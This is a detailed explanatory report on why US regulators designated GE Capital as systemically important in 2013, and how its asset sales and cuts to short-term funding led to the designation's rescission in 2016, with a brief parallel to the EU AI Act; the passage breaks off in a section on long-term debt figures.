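# GE Capital's asset sales, the 2016 removal of its systemic designation, and what they suggest for AI developers

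## Why GE Capital was designated as systemically important in 2013

GE Capital was the finance arm of General Electric (GE), the American industrial company. On 8 July 2013 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, designated GE Capital as a company whose distress could threaten US financial stability. The decision placed it under stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. People in finance often call such companies nonbank systemically important financial institutions (SIFIs). GE then sold most of GE Capital and cut its short-term borrowing by 86%. On 28 June 2016 the Council rescinded the designation, the first time it had done so for any company.

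The EU AI Act has since applied a similar idea to artificial intelligence. It classifies some general-purpose AI models as posing systemic risk and gives their developers extra duties. GE Capital's history, starting with why regulators thought it was dangerous, shows one way a company can leave such a category.

### What GE Capital did and how it funded itself

GE began lending to consumers during the Great Depression so that families short of cash could buy its appliances, according to ProPublica's *How a Loophole Benefits General Electric* (2009). By 2009 GE Capital was also lending against commercial property, leasing aircraft and running credit cards for stores such as Wal-Mart. It had brought in nearly half of GE's net earnings over the previous five years. Although regulators did not class it as a bank, it would have ranked as the seventh-largest in the US. GE Capital owned two fairly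 small deposit-taking institutions in Utah, which put it under the Office of Thrift Supervision, a less strict regulator than the Federal Reserve.

At the end of 2012, the date of most of the Council's figures, GE Capital had $549 billion of assets, about half of which ($277 billion) were loans and leases. It owed $466 billion, including $269 billion of unsecured long-term debt, $30 billion borrowed against pools of its own loans, and $98 billion of short-term funding, according to the document explaining the later rescission (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2016). The short-term funding consisted of $47 billion of deposits, $43 billion of commercial paper, and $8 billion from notes sold to retail investors and very short-term borrowing in the money markets.

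Commercial paper is a company's unsecured promise to repay a sum within days or months. *Written Submission of GE Capital to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Barber, 2010) describes how GE Capital sold it under Mark Barber, GE's deputy treasurer, who ran the programme. GE Capital had issued paper since 1952, with maturities from one day to nine months, and sold it directly to investors, while most issuers used dealers. Each day the treasury staff checked how much paper was falling due, decided how much cash they wanted, and offered a scale of interest rates. The buyers were investment managers, money market funds, government bodies and other companies.

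Commercial paper is cheap funding as long as investors keep buying it. The company usually plans to repay old paper by selling new paper rather than from its own cash. An aircraft lease runs for years and a credit card balance can last for months, so if buyers stay away for even a week, the company has to find the money somewhere else.

Money market funds, the other half of the mechanism, pool investors' cash, buy short-term debt with it, and aim to keep each share worth exactly one dollar. Investors treat the shares much like a bank balance, although the government does not insure them. If a fund's holdings lose so much value that it can no longer support the one-dollar price, it "breaks the buck". Investors who redeem before that happens get a full dollar per share and leave the loss to those who stay, so everyone has a reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

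### GE Capital in the 2008 crisis

The Council had a recent example of this in mind. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day, the Reserve Primary Fund, a $62 billion money market fund, announced that its shares had fallen below $1 after it wrote down $785 million of Lehman debt, about 1.3% of the fund. According to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Proposed Recommendations Regarding Money Market Mutual Fund Reform* (2012), investors pulled more than $300 billion out of prime funds, which buy company debt, within days, and commercial paper markets shut down for even the strongest issuers.

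GE was the largest US issuer of commercial paper that year, with almost $100 billion outstanding at one point, according to ProPublica's *General Electric Tapped Fed to Borrow $16 Billion*. Barber maintained that demand for GE Capital's paper stayed strong throughout September. He also described buyers moving to shorter maturities, which meant that issuers had to sell more paper each day to keep the same amount outstanding. So GE Capital could still sell its paper while its position weakened each week.

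GE's chief executive, Jeffrey Immelt, said publicly in October that the company had never had trouble rolling over its commercial paper, and his finance chief said GE did not plan to use the government's rescue programmes. On 13 October, according to ProPublica's *GE Timeline*, Immelt called Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson about the government's plan to put capital into banks but not into GE Capital. He told Paulson he was "worried about my company and our ability to roll over paper".

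GE Capital then used two government programmes. In the first, the Federal Reserve bought three-month commercial paper directly from issuers, including $16 billion from GE over several weeks. In the second, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, guaranteed new debt issued by banks. GE Capital did not qualify at first, so GE lobbied for wider rules, arguing that the FDIC wanted to encourage lending and that GE Capital was among the country's largest business lenders. The FDIC opened the programme to affiliates of insured banks on 23 October and approved GE Capital on 12 November, after GE agreed to cover any loss.

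Published totals for the guarantee differ widely because they measure different things. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reported $139 billion, the ceiling on eligible debt. GE Capital had issued $74 billion by the end of March 2009. *The Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program*, a chapter of the FDIC's history of the crisis, gives almost $131 billion for everything GE Capital issued over the life of the programme, including short-term paper that matured along the way. Only Citigroup issued more, at $176 billion. GE Capital paid more than $2 billion in fees, and the FDIC never had to pay a claim on its debt. In July 2009, GE announced that it would stop issuing guaranteed commercial paper (GE, 2009).

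Nobody can know whether GE Capital would have defaulted without the help. It held the highest credit ratings in autumn 2008 and never missed a payment. But Scott Sprinzen, who rated GE Capital for Standard & Poor's, told ProPublica that the guarantee had been "of critical importance" and had spared the company an "exorbitant price" for its debt. GE lost its top rating and cut its dividend in early 2009. It also began to reduce GE Capital's reliance on commercial paper. By the end of 2012, before any designation, the amount outstanding had fallen to $43 billion, less than half the 2008 peak.

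### The Council and its test

Congress created the Council in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, its main legislative response to the crisis. The ten voting members include the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates money market funds. Section 113 of the Act lets the Council designate financial companies that are not banks. Large companies like GE Capital had grown outside the rules for banks, and designation gives regulators a way to apply such rules to them.

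The law lets the Council designate a company if it finds that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability. The Council can also designate a company if it finds that the nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness or mix of the company's activities could threaten that stability, whether or not the company is in distress. It designated GE Capital under the first standard.

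The Council's guidance defines these terms. A company is in material financial distress when it is "in imminent danger of insolvency or defaulting on its financial obligations". A threat to financial stability means damage to lending or to how markets work, severe enough to hurt the wider economy significantly. Heavy losses for a company's own shareholders and lenders would therefore not be enough.

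Congress also listed ten factors that the Council must consider. Four concern the company's own finances: its leverage, off-balance-sheet exposures, financial assets, and liabilities, including its reliance on short-term funding. Three concern who depends on it: other large financial companies; borrowers in general and the markets that rely on it for liquidity; and low-income, minority or underserved communities. The other three are how far it manages assets for others instead of owning them, how it is already regulated, and a broad factor that includes its size and interconnectedness. The Council may add any other risk it thinks relevant. Congress did not weight the factors or set a threshold for designation, so the outcome depends on the regulators' judgement.

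Once the Council has designated a company, the Federal Reserve supervises it and must apply "enhanced prudential standards", stricter rules on matters such as capital and liquidity. Tarullo called this a statutory obligation in *Opening Statement by Governor Daniel K. Tarullo*, when the Federal Reserve settled its rules for GE Capital in 2015. The Federal Reserve already supervised GE Capital by 2013 because the company owned a savings institution, so designation expanded the powers of its existing supervisor. The Council must review each designation at least once a year and rescind it if two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, find that the company no longer meets the standard for designation.

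Under the distress standard, the Council assumes that a company is already close to insolvency or default and works out what would happen to everyone else, rather than estimating how likely the company is to fail. Good credit ratings and cautious management are therefore a weak defence. In its request for rescission, GE Capital (2016) called distress unlikely, but it still had to argue that distress would do little harm.

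A fair objection to this approach is that it would treat two companies with the same debts and customers much alike, even if one were far safer, although the ten factors include leverage, which partly answers the objection. The main argument for the Council's approach is what happened in 2008. GE Capital had the best ratings available that autumn and was in two rescue programmes by the end of the year, so it would probably have passed a test that relied on estimates of its likelihood of failure. Assuming distress also gives the company a different target, which is to reduce the damage its failure would do.

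### Exposure: commercial paper and the run on funds

The Council considers three ways a company could cause harm, which it calls transmission channels. One is exposure, in which the company's lenders, trading partners and investors take losses large enough to damage them. For GE Capital, most of the concern was about commercial paper. In 2012 the company was the largest participant in the US commercial paper market, with a share of 3.3%.

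The Council was worried about who held GE Capital's paper. Most of the holders were large financial institutions with many ties to one another. The holders included 51 money market funds, by GE's own count. The 3.3% share would not be alarming on its own, since a market can replace that much of its paper.

If GE Capital could not repay its maturing commercial paper, the money market funds holding it would have to mark it down immediately, even if a bankruptcy court might recover some of the money years later. Some funds would break the buck, meaning their shares would fall below $1. Their investors would ask for their money back, and investors in other funds would start to do the same because they could not easily tell which funds were safe. To pay them, fund managers would sell what they could and stop buying new commercial paper. Other companies, including large banks, would then find fewer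 buyers when they tried to roll over their own paper. Banks that could not renew their funding would lend and trade less, so the trouble at GE Capital would reach borrowers that had never dealt with it.

The middle of this chain has the best support, because investors did run from prime funds in 2008 after one of them lost little more than 1%. The opening step is harder to check. The Council said the funds held "significant amounts" of GE Capital paper, but neither its 2016 account nor GE's shows how much any one fund held, so it is unclear how many of the 51 would have broken the buck. GE Capital's assets exceeded its liabilities by about $83 billion, which suggests that its creditors would eventually have recovered much of their money. But a company can run out of cash while its assets still exceed its debts, and a money market fund cannot wait to be repaid.

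The last step, from funds to banks, also has a precedent, though a less clear one. The FDIC tracked the gap between the rate banks charge each other for loans and the rate on US Treasury bills, a common measure of how much banks trust each other. The gap is normally just under a quarter of a percentage point. By 9 October 2008 it had reached 4.15 points, and banks had almost stopped lending to each other. But mortgage losses were spreading through the same banks at the same time, so the run on the funds explains only part of the strain.

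Regulators could also have addressed this chain by reforming money market funds, and they were trying to. On 3 June 2013 the Council first voted on GE Capital, and the SEC's chair then briefed members at the same meeting about reform of the funds. In July 2014 the SEC adopted rules that let the share price of prime funds for institutional investors float, mostly from October 2016. When the Council assessed GE Capital in 2013, these funds still promised investors a dollar a share.

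Besides commercial paper, GE Capital was linked to the financial system through credit lines, which were worth about $49 billion from 54 financial institutions in mid-2012. These were promises by banks to lend on demand, so in distress GE Capital would have drawn on them just when the banks were short of cash themselves. The Council also counted the company's long-term debt, securitisation debt and derivatives, though it judged GE Capital's role in derivatives markets to be small. GE put the total exposure of the world's most systemically important banks to GE Capital at $19 billion. Spread across all of those banks, a loss of that size would be uncomfortable but probably survivable, which is another reason to think the Council's argument rested mainly on the risk of a run on GE Capital's funding.

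The Council also said that in a panic, investors would not know which banks and funds had lent to GE Capital, or how much, and might pull back from all of them. This could happen even without large losses.

### Forced sales of assets

The second way GE Capital's distress could have spread was through asset prices. A company that cannot borrow has to sell assets, and selling a large amount quickly drives prices down. Other institutions with similar assets then have to record losses, and some of them sell too. The Council found that GE Capital's portfolio was comparable in size and make-up to those of the largest financial institutions, so its sales would have lowered the prices of assets they also held.

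If its funding had dried up, GE Capital might have had to sell about $36 billion of its less liquid assets within a year. At the end of 2012 it had $98 billion of short-term funding and another $44 billion of long-term debt due within a year, $142 billion in total. It held $57 billion in cash and other assets it could sell easily, and could draw $49 billion from bank credit lines. This estimate is crude. It is too harsh in assuming that nobody renews any funding for a year and every depositor leaves, and in ignoring borrowers' continuing payments to GE Capital. It also assumes that every bank honours its credit line in the middle of a crisis. Still, most of what GE Capital had left to sell was loans and leases, which were among its least liquid assets.

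Deposits gave GE Capital limited protection because most were of a kind the Council regarded as less stable. Its US institutions held about $30 billion in deposits, of which $26 billion were brokered, meaning they came through intermediaries and not from the bank's own customers.

GE Capital could also have raised cash by lending less. This would have been easier for the company than selling loans at a loss, but it would have hurt its customers.

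### The loss of a lender

The third route is the loss of a critical function or service that people rely on and cannot readily replace. GE Capital was one of the largest US lenders to mid-sized companies, in consumer credit cards and similar revolving credit, and in aviation. The Council counted more than 243,000 commercial customers, 201,000 small businesses and 57 million consumers in the United States. The consumer figure may be too high, because GE Capital (2015) described it to the Federal Reserve as 57 million consumer lending accounts, and one person can hold several.

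The Council gave this channel less weight than exposure and forced sales, but concluded that it might make both of them worse. Most of these customers could probably have found another lender in normal times, but the Council was concerned that GE Capital might fail in a weak economy, when other lenders would also be cutting back. GE would have found it awkward to dispute this, because in 2008 it had made much the same argument to the FDIC, saying that GE Capital's importance to business lending was a reason to guarantee its debt.

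The Council also considered how hard it would be to wind up GE Capital. The company operated in many states and countries, its units lent to each other and shared services, and there was no global framework for closing such a group in an orderly way. The Council believed these problems would have worsened a crisis rather than caused one.

### The vote

In the first of its two votes on GE Capital, on 3 June 2013, the Council unanimously supported proposing to designate the company, with the SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, recusing herself (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2013). It also voted unanimously to propose designating the insurer American International Group (AIG). Members split 7 to 2 on a third company, which the minutes do not name, so their agreement on GE Capital was not automatic.

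The final vote came on 8 July. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Resolution Approving Final Determination Regarding American International Group, Inc* (2013), which also covers GE Capital, records nine votes in favour of designating GE Capital and none opposed, with White again recused. GE Capital could have contested the proposal at a hearing before the vote but did not request one.

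## How GE sold most of GE Capital

GE Capital had already been shrinking for almost five years when the Council voted on 8 July 2013. The vote did not require it to sell anything, and it kept shrinking at much the same pace until April 2015, when GE announced that it would sell most of what was left.

### Gradual shrinking, 2008 to 2014

GE Capital had about $661 billion of assets at the end of 2008, its chief executive wrote in a letter to the Federal Reserve (Sherin, 2015). Its assets fell to $549 billion by the end of 2012 and $501 billion by the end of 2014, an average drop of about $28 billion a year before the designation and $24 billion a year after it. GE Capital made more than 40 disposals over this period, including property and mortgage loans.

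Some of the later deals were for whole banks. In 2014 GE sold its consumer bank in Sweden, Denmark and Norway to the Spanish bank Santander for $2.3 billion, according to its revised accounts for that year. It also agreed to sell Budapest Bank, which had about $3.4 billion of assets, to the Hungarian government. Early in 2015 it agreed to sell its consumer loans in Australia and New Zealand, worth about $7.5 billion, to a group that included the investment firms Värde Partners and KKR. These and similar deals, together with the much larger separation of Synchrony, would have cut GE Capital's total assets by about $94 billion even if GE had announced nothing further.

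### The separation of Synchrony

Synchrony Financial was GE Capital's U.S. consumer lending business and the country's largest provider of store-branded credit cards. It had been part of GE for more than 80 years. GE separated it in two steps, without selling it to a single buyer.

In the summer of 2014, GE sold about 15% of Synchrony's shares to the public, which raised $2.8 billion after costs and gave Synchrony a market price and capital of its own. GE and Synchrony had shared systems and staff for decades, so they then spent more than a year building what the lender needed to run alone (Stanek, 2015, *GE Completes the Separation of Synchrony Financial*).

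In the second step, on 19 October 2015, GE offered its shareholders Synchrony shares in exchange for their GE shares. To encourage them, it priced the Synchrony shares at a 7% discount, so a shareholder who gave up $100 of GE stock would get about $107.53 of Synchrony stock. GE also capped the exchange at 1.1308 Synchrony shares for each GE share, which limited how much it would give away if prices moved against it (GE, 2015). The final ratio was 1.0505.

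GE needed shareholders to turn in 671 million GE shares in exchange for all 705 million Synchrony shares it still owned. GE (2015) reported when the offer closed in November that they had offered 2.1 billion, 3.2 times as many. GE therefore accepted about 31% of what each holder had offered, except that people with fewer than 100 shares could swap all of them. It retired the shares it received, which made up about 6.6% of its stock and were worth $20.4 billion at the market price. The discount on the Synchrony shares was worth roughly $1.5 billion to the shareholders who took part, and those who kept their GE shares in effect paid for it.

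The swap removed a business with about $83 billion of assets from GE Capital in a single day. It brought in no cash, but Synchrony took its own debts with it, including $41 billion of deposits. Because of the separation, the Federal Reserve agreed that GE Capital was no longer a savings and loan holding company, the status that had put it under Federal Reserve supervision before 2013. From then on, the designation was the only reason the Federal Reserve supervised the group as a whole.

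### The Exit Plan of 10 April 2015

GE's board approved the Exit Plan on 2 April 2015, and GE announced it eight days later. GE said that large lenders dependent on market funding were finding it harder to earn acceptable returns, and that it was a good time to sell. Over the next 24 months, GE planned to sell GE Capital's commercial property business, most of its commercial lending and leasing, and all of its remaining consumer lending, including every bank it owned. It would keep the financing businesses that served its industrial customers. GE (2015) also committed to working with regulators to end GE Capital's systemic designation.

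Published figures for the plan's size differ because GE measured it in different ways. In the announcement, GE said the businesses for sale had about $200 billion of ending net investment (ENI), its own measure of GE Capital's size. Three weeks later, Sherin told the Federal Reserve that GE would sell about $225 billion of assets. His letter also gave a wider count of $264 billion, which included cash and some old insurance assets. By December 2015, GE Capital's figure for the same plan was $216 billion.

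GE's *Form 10-K* for 2016 defines ENI as the capital GE has invested in the finance business, which is the business's borrowings plus its equity, with some adjustments. This equals the assets of continuing operations minus liabilities that bear no interest, such as unpaid bills. GE usually left out cash as well. At the end of 2014, GE Capital therefore had $501 billion of total assets but only $363 billion of ENI. Similarly, Synchrony's departure cut total assets by about $83 billion but ENI by only $65 billion.

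ENI is a reasonable measure for a shareholder who wants to know how much capital the finance business ties up. Total assets are closer to what the Council cared about, because a company in distress may have to sell whatever it owns, regardless of how it funded the purchase. GE Capital also seems to have shrunk faster when measured by ENI, which fell by about a third from $538 billion between 2008 and 2014, while total assets fell by about a quarter.

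### Buyers and methods

GE announced the largest property deal on the same day as the plan. Funds managed by the American investment firm Blackstone agreed to buy most of the assets of GE Capital Real Estate, and the US bank Wells Fargo would take some of the loans whose borrowers were paying on time. GE valued its property deals at about $26.5 billion, including preliminary agreements with other buyers for $4 billion of assets, so the Blackstone and Wells Fargo part was about $22.5 billion. By December 2015 GE had sold about $33 billion of commercial property assets, some of them to the Japanese bank Shinsei.

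GE left much of its commercial lending by selling whole businesses. In a sale of this kind the buyer takes over a working operation, with its loans, its customers and usually its staff, and can carry on lending. The biggest was a sale to Wells Fargo of three businesses with about $33.8 billion of assets: one financed dealers' stock, one financed equipment purchases from manufacturers, and one lent to companies directly. GE Capital (2015), in the plan it filed with regulators for winding itself up in a crisis, listed many others:

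- its vehicle fleet business, with $10.2 billion of assets, to the Canadian company Element Financial and to Arval, part of the French bank BNP Paribas
- its US healthcare lending business, with $8.7 billion, to Capital One
- its truck and trailer lending business in the US and Canada, with $8.2 billion, to Bank of Montreal
- its commercial lending and leasing business in Japan, with $5.5 billion, to a company in the Sumitomo Mitsui group

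These figures measure the assets GE Capital sold. Buyers could have paid more or less than these amounts.

Selling a portfolio of loans is simpler than selling a lending business. The buyer pays for the right to collect the repayments, and the seller closes or keeps the operation that made the loans. GE left British home lending this way, selling about $13.1 billion of assets to several buyers. It also sold Global Jet Capital a portfolio of corporate aircraft loans, with about $2.1 billion of assets, for a price it did not report separately. The Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests Canada's public pension fund, bought a portfolio of bank loans and GE's business of lending to companies owned by private equity firms. The portfolio and the business together had about $12.1 billion of assets.

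The two methods affect a lender's debts differently. When GE sold a bank such as Budapest Bank, the bank's deposits went to the buyer along with its loans. When it sold a portfolio, GE Capital received cash but still owed the money it had borrowed to make the loans. Sherin told the Federal Reserve that the sales would build up cash before those debts fell due. This helps explain why GE Capital's cash and similar holdings rose from $57 billion at the end of 2012 to $77 billion in March 2016, while the rest of the company shrank.

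The last method applied only to deposits. GE Capital Bank, an insured bank in Utah, took savings from the public through a website and brokers. Deposits are debts that a bank owes its customers, so Goldman Sachs took on the duty to repay about $16 billion of them. It also acquired the bank's online deposit platform. The transfer closed on 18 April 2016 and left GE Capital with no deposits insured by the US government. GE had said it would wind down the rest of the bank.

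GE Capital was selling in a strong market. Within a month of the announcement, it had received more than 450 enquiries from banks, private equity firms, insurers, government investment funds and pension plans. Many of the eventual buyers were banks that regulators already supervised. Wells Fargo agreed to buy at least $37 billion of assets, including a $3.4 billion railcar business but excluding its share of the property loans. Much of GE Capital's lending therefore stayed in the financial system under different owners.

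### Progress by June 2016

By 18 December 2015 GE Capital had closed $188 billion of sales and had another $64 billion under signed agreements or in exclusive talks. It was aiming for a total of $310 billion, made up of the Exit Plan and $94 billion of disposals already under way. It was still negotiating the sale of its French and German equipment and receivables finance businesses, which had $12.8 billion of assets, because the prospective buyer's offer had to go to employee councils first.

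On 31 March 2016 GE asked the Council to rescind the designation. By then it had signed deals worth about $165 billion under the Exit Plan and closed $145 billion of them, and it described its transformation as nearly 80% complete (GE, 2016). That figure falls between the closed deals, which were 73% of the original $200 billion, and the signed deals, which were 83%. In late June GE said the plan was nearly 90% complete, with $180 billion signed (*U.S. Regulators*, 2016). This percentage matches the signed deals, some of which may not yet have closed. GE considered itself a year ahead of schedule and expected to be largely finished by the end of 2016.

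The Financial Stability Oversight Council used figures from GE to break down everything GE Capital had disposed of since the end of 2012.

| What GE Capital disposed of | Assets ($ billion) | Main method | Buyers or recipients include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchrony | 87 | Share offering, then share exchange | Public investors, GE shareholders |
| Foreign banks | 14 | Sale of whole banks | Santander, Hungarian government |
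| Other consumer finance | 24 | Sale of loans and other assets | Värde Partners, KKR |
| Commercial lending and leasing | 99 | Sale of businesses and portfolios | Wells Fargo, Canada Pension Plan Investment Board |
| Commercial property | 50 | Sale of loans and properties | Blackstone, Wells Fargo |
| **Total as stated** | **272** | | |

The five rows add up to $274 billion. Rounding can account for the difference, because GE Capital built the table from nine smaller items and rounded each to the nearest billion. It also valued the items on different dates, using the end of 2014 for the Exit Plan sales and the day each deal closed for everything else. This is probably why Synchrony is listed at $87 billion here but at $83 billion in GE Capital's December 2015 filing, which used end-2014 values. The total is a fair guide to the scale of the sales, but it does not measure GE Capital's size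 on any one date. It also leaves out the deposits that went to Goldman Sachs, since those were liabilities.

### What GE kept

GE kept three financing businesses. GE Capital Aviation Services leased and financed aircraft for airlines. At the end of 2014 it owned 1,443 commercial aircraft, all but three of them on lease. GE was still expanding this business as it prepared to sell the others, and bought Milestone Aviation, which leases helicopters, for about $1.8 billion in January 2015. Energy Financial Services held more than $15 billion of investments in energy and water projects, often with terms of 20 to 30 years. Industrial Finance, which GE created in October 2015, financed hospital equipment and bought unpaid customer invoices from GE's factories.

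GE also kept an insurance business that it had stopped expanding in 2006. It consisted mainly of life and health insurance and annuities, with about $38 billion of assets at the end of 2014. GE planned to pay claims until the policies ran out rather than sell the business. Sherin left these assets out when he told the Federal Reserve how small GE Capital would become, saying that insurance regulators already supervised them and GE was adding no new policies.

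He estimated that $95 billion would remain, $45 billion of it in the United States. Including cash and insurance, GE Capital expected to have about $144 billion. At the end of March 2016 it still had $265 billion, including $77 billion in cash and similar holdings and $36 billion in the insurance business. By the end of September its assets had fallen to $203 billion, according to GE's *Form 10-Q* (2016).

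### The cost, and what GE promised shareholders

GE announced that the plan would cost about $16 billion after tax in the first quarter of 2015, and that $12 billion of this would involve no cash payment. It estimated a total cost of about $23 billion through 2016, about $6 billion of it in cash. The note *Summary of Significant Accounting Policies* in GE's 2015 accounts records $22 billion for that year alone.

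The largest part, $9.5 billion, was losses on businesses that GE had sold or was about to sell, including goodwill, the amount a company once paid for a business above the value of its identifiable assets. Another $6.5 billion was tax, mostly on foreign profits that GE now expected to bring back to the US. A further $4.7 billion came from GE's decision to hold certain assets for less time. A lender that plans to keep a loan until it is repaid can value it on all its future payments, but if it plans to sell the loan soon, the price a buyer would pay matters more. The remainder was mainly a write-down on a coal-fired power plant and restructuring costs.

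GE recorded these charges when it decided to sell businesses rather than when the sales closed. In late June 2015 GE brought forward the sale of more commercial lending businesses, and ABF Journal (2015), a trade publication on business lending, reported a further charge of about $4.3 billion. GE said this charge fell within the original estimate and would not require cash. The $22 billion does not include the $3.4 billion gain GE recorded on the Synchrony exchange, so the net accounting cost of leaving finance was somewhat lower.

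GE told shareholders they could receive more than $90 billion by 2018 through dividends, share purchases and the Synchrony exchange. The board authorised GE to buy back up to $50 billion of its shares. GE Capital would help pay for this by sending its parent about $35 billion in dividends as it sold assets, if regulators approved. GE expected its industrial businesses to provide more than 90% of its earnings by 2018, up from 58% in 2014.

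GE's *Financial results & Company highlights* (2016) reports, under a heading that refers to cash, that GE returned $33 billion to investors in 2015. GE explained in its next annual report that this sum included the $20.4 billion Synchrony exchange, in which shareholders received stock instead of cash. GE Capital sent its parent $4.3 billion in 2015 and planned to send $18 billion in 2016.

### The reorganisation of December 2015

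Selling the businesses created a legal problem for GE. General Electric Capital Corporation (GECC), the company at the top of GE Capital, had issued most of GE Capital's bonds, and the bond contracts contained covenants, which are promises that limit what a borrower may do. Covenants often restrict a borrower from disposing of most of the assets that support its debt. GE solved this by merging GECC into itself, which it completed by 3 December 2015. GE took over GECC's outstanding debts, most of which it had already guaranteed in April.

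GE moved GECC's businesses into a new company, GE Capital Global Holdings, which GE owned directly. This company did no business of its own but had two subsidiaries. GE Capital US Holdings owned the American assets and ran the American business, while GE Capital International Holdings, a British company, did the same for nearly everything abroad. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority supervised the international company. GE wanted its regulators to accept the new structure and regarded the reorganisation as a key step towards ending the designation.

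The debts moved to GE on paper, but GE Capital agreed to pay GE whatever was needed to service the former GECC bonds. In March 2016 it owed its parent $74 billion under this arrangement. The international company needed its own debts to match its assets, so in September 2015 GE Capital had offered to swap investors' old bonds for new ones lasting six months, five, ten or twenty years. Investors offered so many bonds that GE raised the limit from $30 billion to $36 billion.

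The split was meant to keep trouble on one side from reaching the other. Each side would rely on its own funding, so a funding problem abroad would be less likely to drain cash from the US. By October 2015, GE Capital had also eliminated about 45% of the legal entities it had in 2011. The two sides were less separate in their day-to-day operations. They would still provide critical services to each other, and 98% of these would go from the American company to the international one, so the foreign business could not easily have operated alone.

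GECC ceased to exist in the reorganisation, but its designation passed to its successor, GE Capital Global Holdings, which remained under the Federal Reserve's supervision until the Council voted again.

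## How GE Capital cut its short-term funding

At the end of 2012 GE Capital had $98 billion of short-term funding, which its lenders could take back or refuse to renew at short notice. By spring 2016 it had cut this by 86%, to $14 billion, keeping some commercial paper and some deposits. It repaid part of the debt with money from asset sales and transferred part of it with the businesses it sold. GE took over or guaranteed nearly all of the market debt that remained.

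### Using asset sales to repay debt

A lender that repays old commercial paper by selling new paper keeps its total debt the same. To reduce its debt, it needs cash from a source other than borrowing, such as loan sales.

Suppose a lender has $100 million of loans, funded with $30 million of commercial paper, $50 million of bonds and $20 million from its shareholders. It sells $30 million of the loans for the value in its accounts and keeps the cash until the paper falls due. Then it repays the holders and sells no new paper. The bonds and the shareholders' money now fund all of its remaining $70 million of loans, so it no longer depends on investors being willing to buy its commercial paper.

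The lender needs a good price for this to work. If buyers paid only $27 million, the lender would be $3 million short of what it owed, and its shareholders would bear the loss. A company that starts selling before it has to, as GE did, has a better chance of getting a fair price, though GE still recorded losses on many of its sales.

Commercial paper is the easiest debt to remove in this way. GE Capital's paper never ran for more than nine months, so the company could have eliminated it in that time by selling no more and repaying what came due, as long as it had the cash. Bonds can have decades left, and a company usually has to buy them back from investors to repay them early. GE reported that GE Capital bought back $4.9 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter of 2016 and lost $414 million doing so, about 8% of the amount bought back.

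According to the same accounts, GE Capital received $36.5 billion that quarter from selling businesses, almost all of it from commercial lending and leasing. It repaid $14.0 billion more than it borrowed, paid $7.6 billion in dividends, nearly all to GE, and put $3.6 billion into bank deposits maturing in July. Its cash still rose by $5.7 billion. GE Capital could afford both the repayments and the dividends, but the money it sent to GE was no longer available to repay lenders.

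GE was selling assets faster than its bonds fell due, so GE Capital had to keep paying interest on bonds after it had sold the loans they funded, while the proceeds sat in cash. GE expected these extra interest costs to last until about 2019, when it planned to return to a normal level of cash.

When a business's debts left with it, as Synchrony's did, GE Capital did not have to repay them. The loans still needed funding after they changed hands. Sherin told the Federal Reserve that the buyers would fund the loans with deposits and other capital, and that this would largely end the concentration of unsecured debt at GE Capital.

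### Where the $84 billion reduction came from

The table uses the Financial Stability Oversight Council's figures. For 2016, it uses the Council's 2015 Adjusted figures, which reflect sales completed by 31 March 2016 and the April transfer of deposits to Goldman Sachs. The 2016 long-term debt figure is instead the balance on 31 March 2016.

| Source of funding | End of 2012 ($ billion) | 2016 ($ billion) | Change |
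|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial paper | 43 | 5 | −88% |
| Deposits | 47 | 9 | −80% |
| Other short-term funding | 8 | 0 | −100% |
| **Total short-term funding** | **98** | **14** | **−86%** |
| Securitisation debt | 30 | 3 | −90% |
| Unsecured long-term debt | 269 | 159 | −41% |

Commercial paper and deposits each fell by $38 billion, and the other short-term sources accounted for the remaining $8 billion.

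GE Capital roughly halved in size over this period, so its short-term funding would probably have fallen anyway. This funding made up 21% of its liabilities in 2012 and 6% in 2016. If the share had stayed at 21%, GE Capital would have had about $48 billion of short-term funding in 2016. So about $50 billion of the reduction is in line with the company's shrinking, and the other $34 billion reflects a change in how it funded its remaining business.

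GE Capital's commercial paper had already fallen by about $18 billion between the end of 2012 and the start of the Exit Plan. Under the plan, GE cut it from $25 billion to $5 billion, meeting the end-of-2015 target that Sherin had given the Federal Reserve.

GE Capital's commercial paper averaged $5.0 billion in the first quarter of 2016 and never exceeded $5.1 billion, so the company does not seem to have repaid debt just before the reporting date to make its borrowing look small. Its share of the US commercial paper market fell from 3.3% to less than 0.1%. Fifty-one money market funds had held its paper, but none did by the end of 2015, which removed the most direct way for a failure at GE Capital to start a run on those funds.

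GE also sold its own commercial paper, which does not appear in GE Capital's figures. That paper averaged $12.7 billion in the first quarter of 2016 and peaked at $17.4 billion. GE repaid most of it before the quarter ended, using cash it held abroad. Investors who had stopped buying GE Capital's paper could still have been lending to its parent.

GE Capital's US deposits fell from $30 billion at the end of 2012 to zero, and its foreign deposits fell from about $17 billion to $9 billion. US deposits must have risen considerably before they fell, because GE Capital counted $58 billion of deposits leaving with Synchrony and GE Capital Bank.

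The $9 billion of deposits left in 2016 was in banks outside the United States and made up 4% of GE Capital's liabilities. GE had owned 15 foreign banking entities in 2012. In March 2016 it still had seven deposit-taking banks abroad, which it also planned to sell.

**Other short-term funding.** GE Capital closed Interest Plus, its programme of notes for retail investors, at the end of August 2015. Its 2016 figures include no overnight borrowing from other banks.

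The Council did not count GE Capital's securitisation debt as short-term funding. In a securitisation, a lender puts loans into a separate pool and sells notes that are repaid from that pool. Holders of GE Capital's securitisation notes had no claim on its other assets, but the Council thought a steep cut in the company's credit rating could still lower the notes' value.

Sherin said GE Capital would stop relying on securitisation, apart from small programmes, once Synchrony had left, and expected the balance to fall to "essentially zero". The balance was $2.8 billion at the end of March 2016. GE Capital had issued $0.2 billion during the quarter, and $0.5 billion had matured.

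### Two figures for long-term debt

The Council's document gives two sets of figures for the fall in GE Capital's long-term debt. The text shows a drop from $269 billion to $159 billion, or 41%, while the table at the end shows a drop from $225 billion to $113 billion, or 50%.

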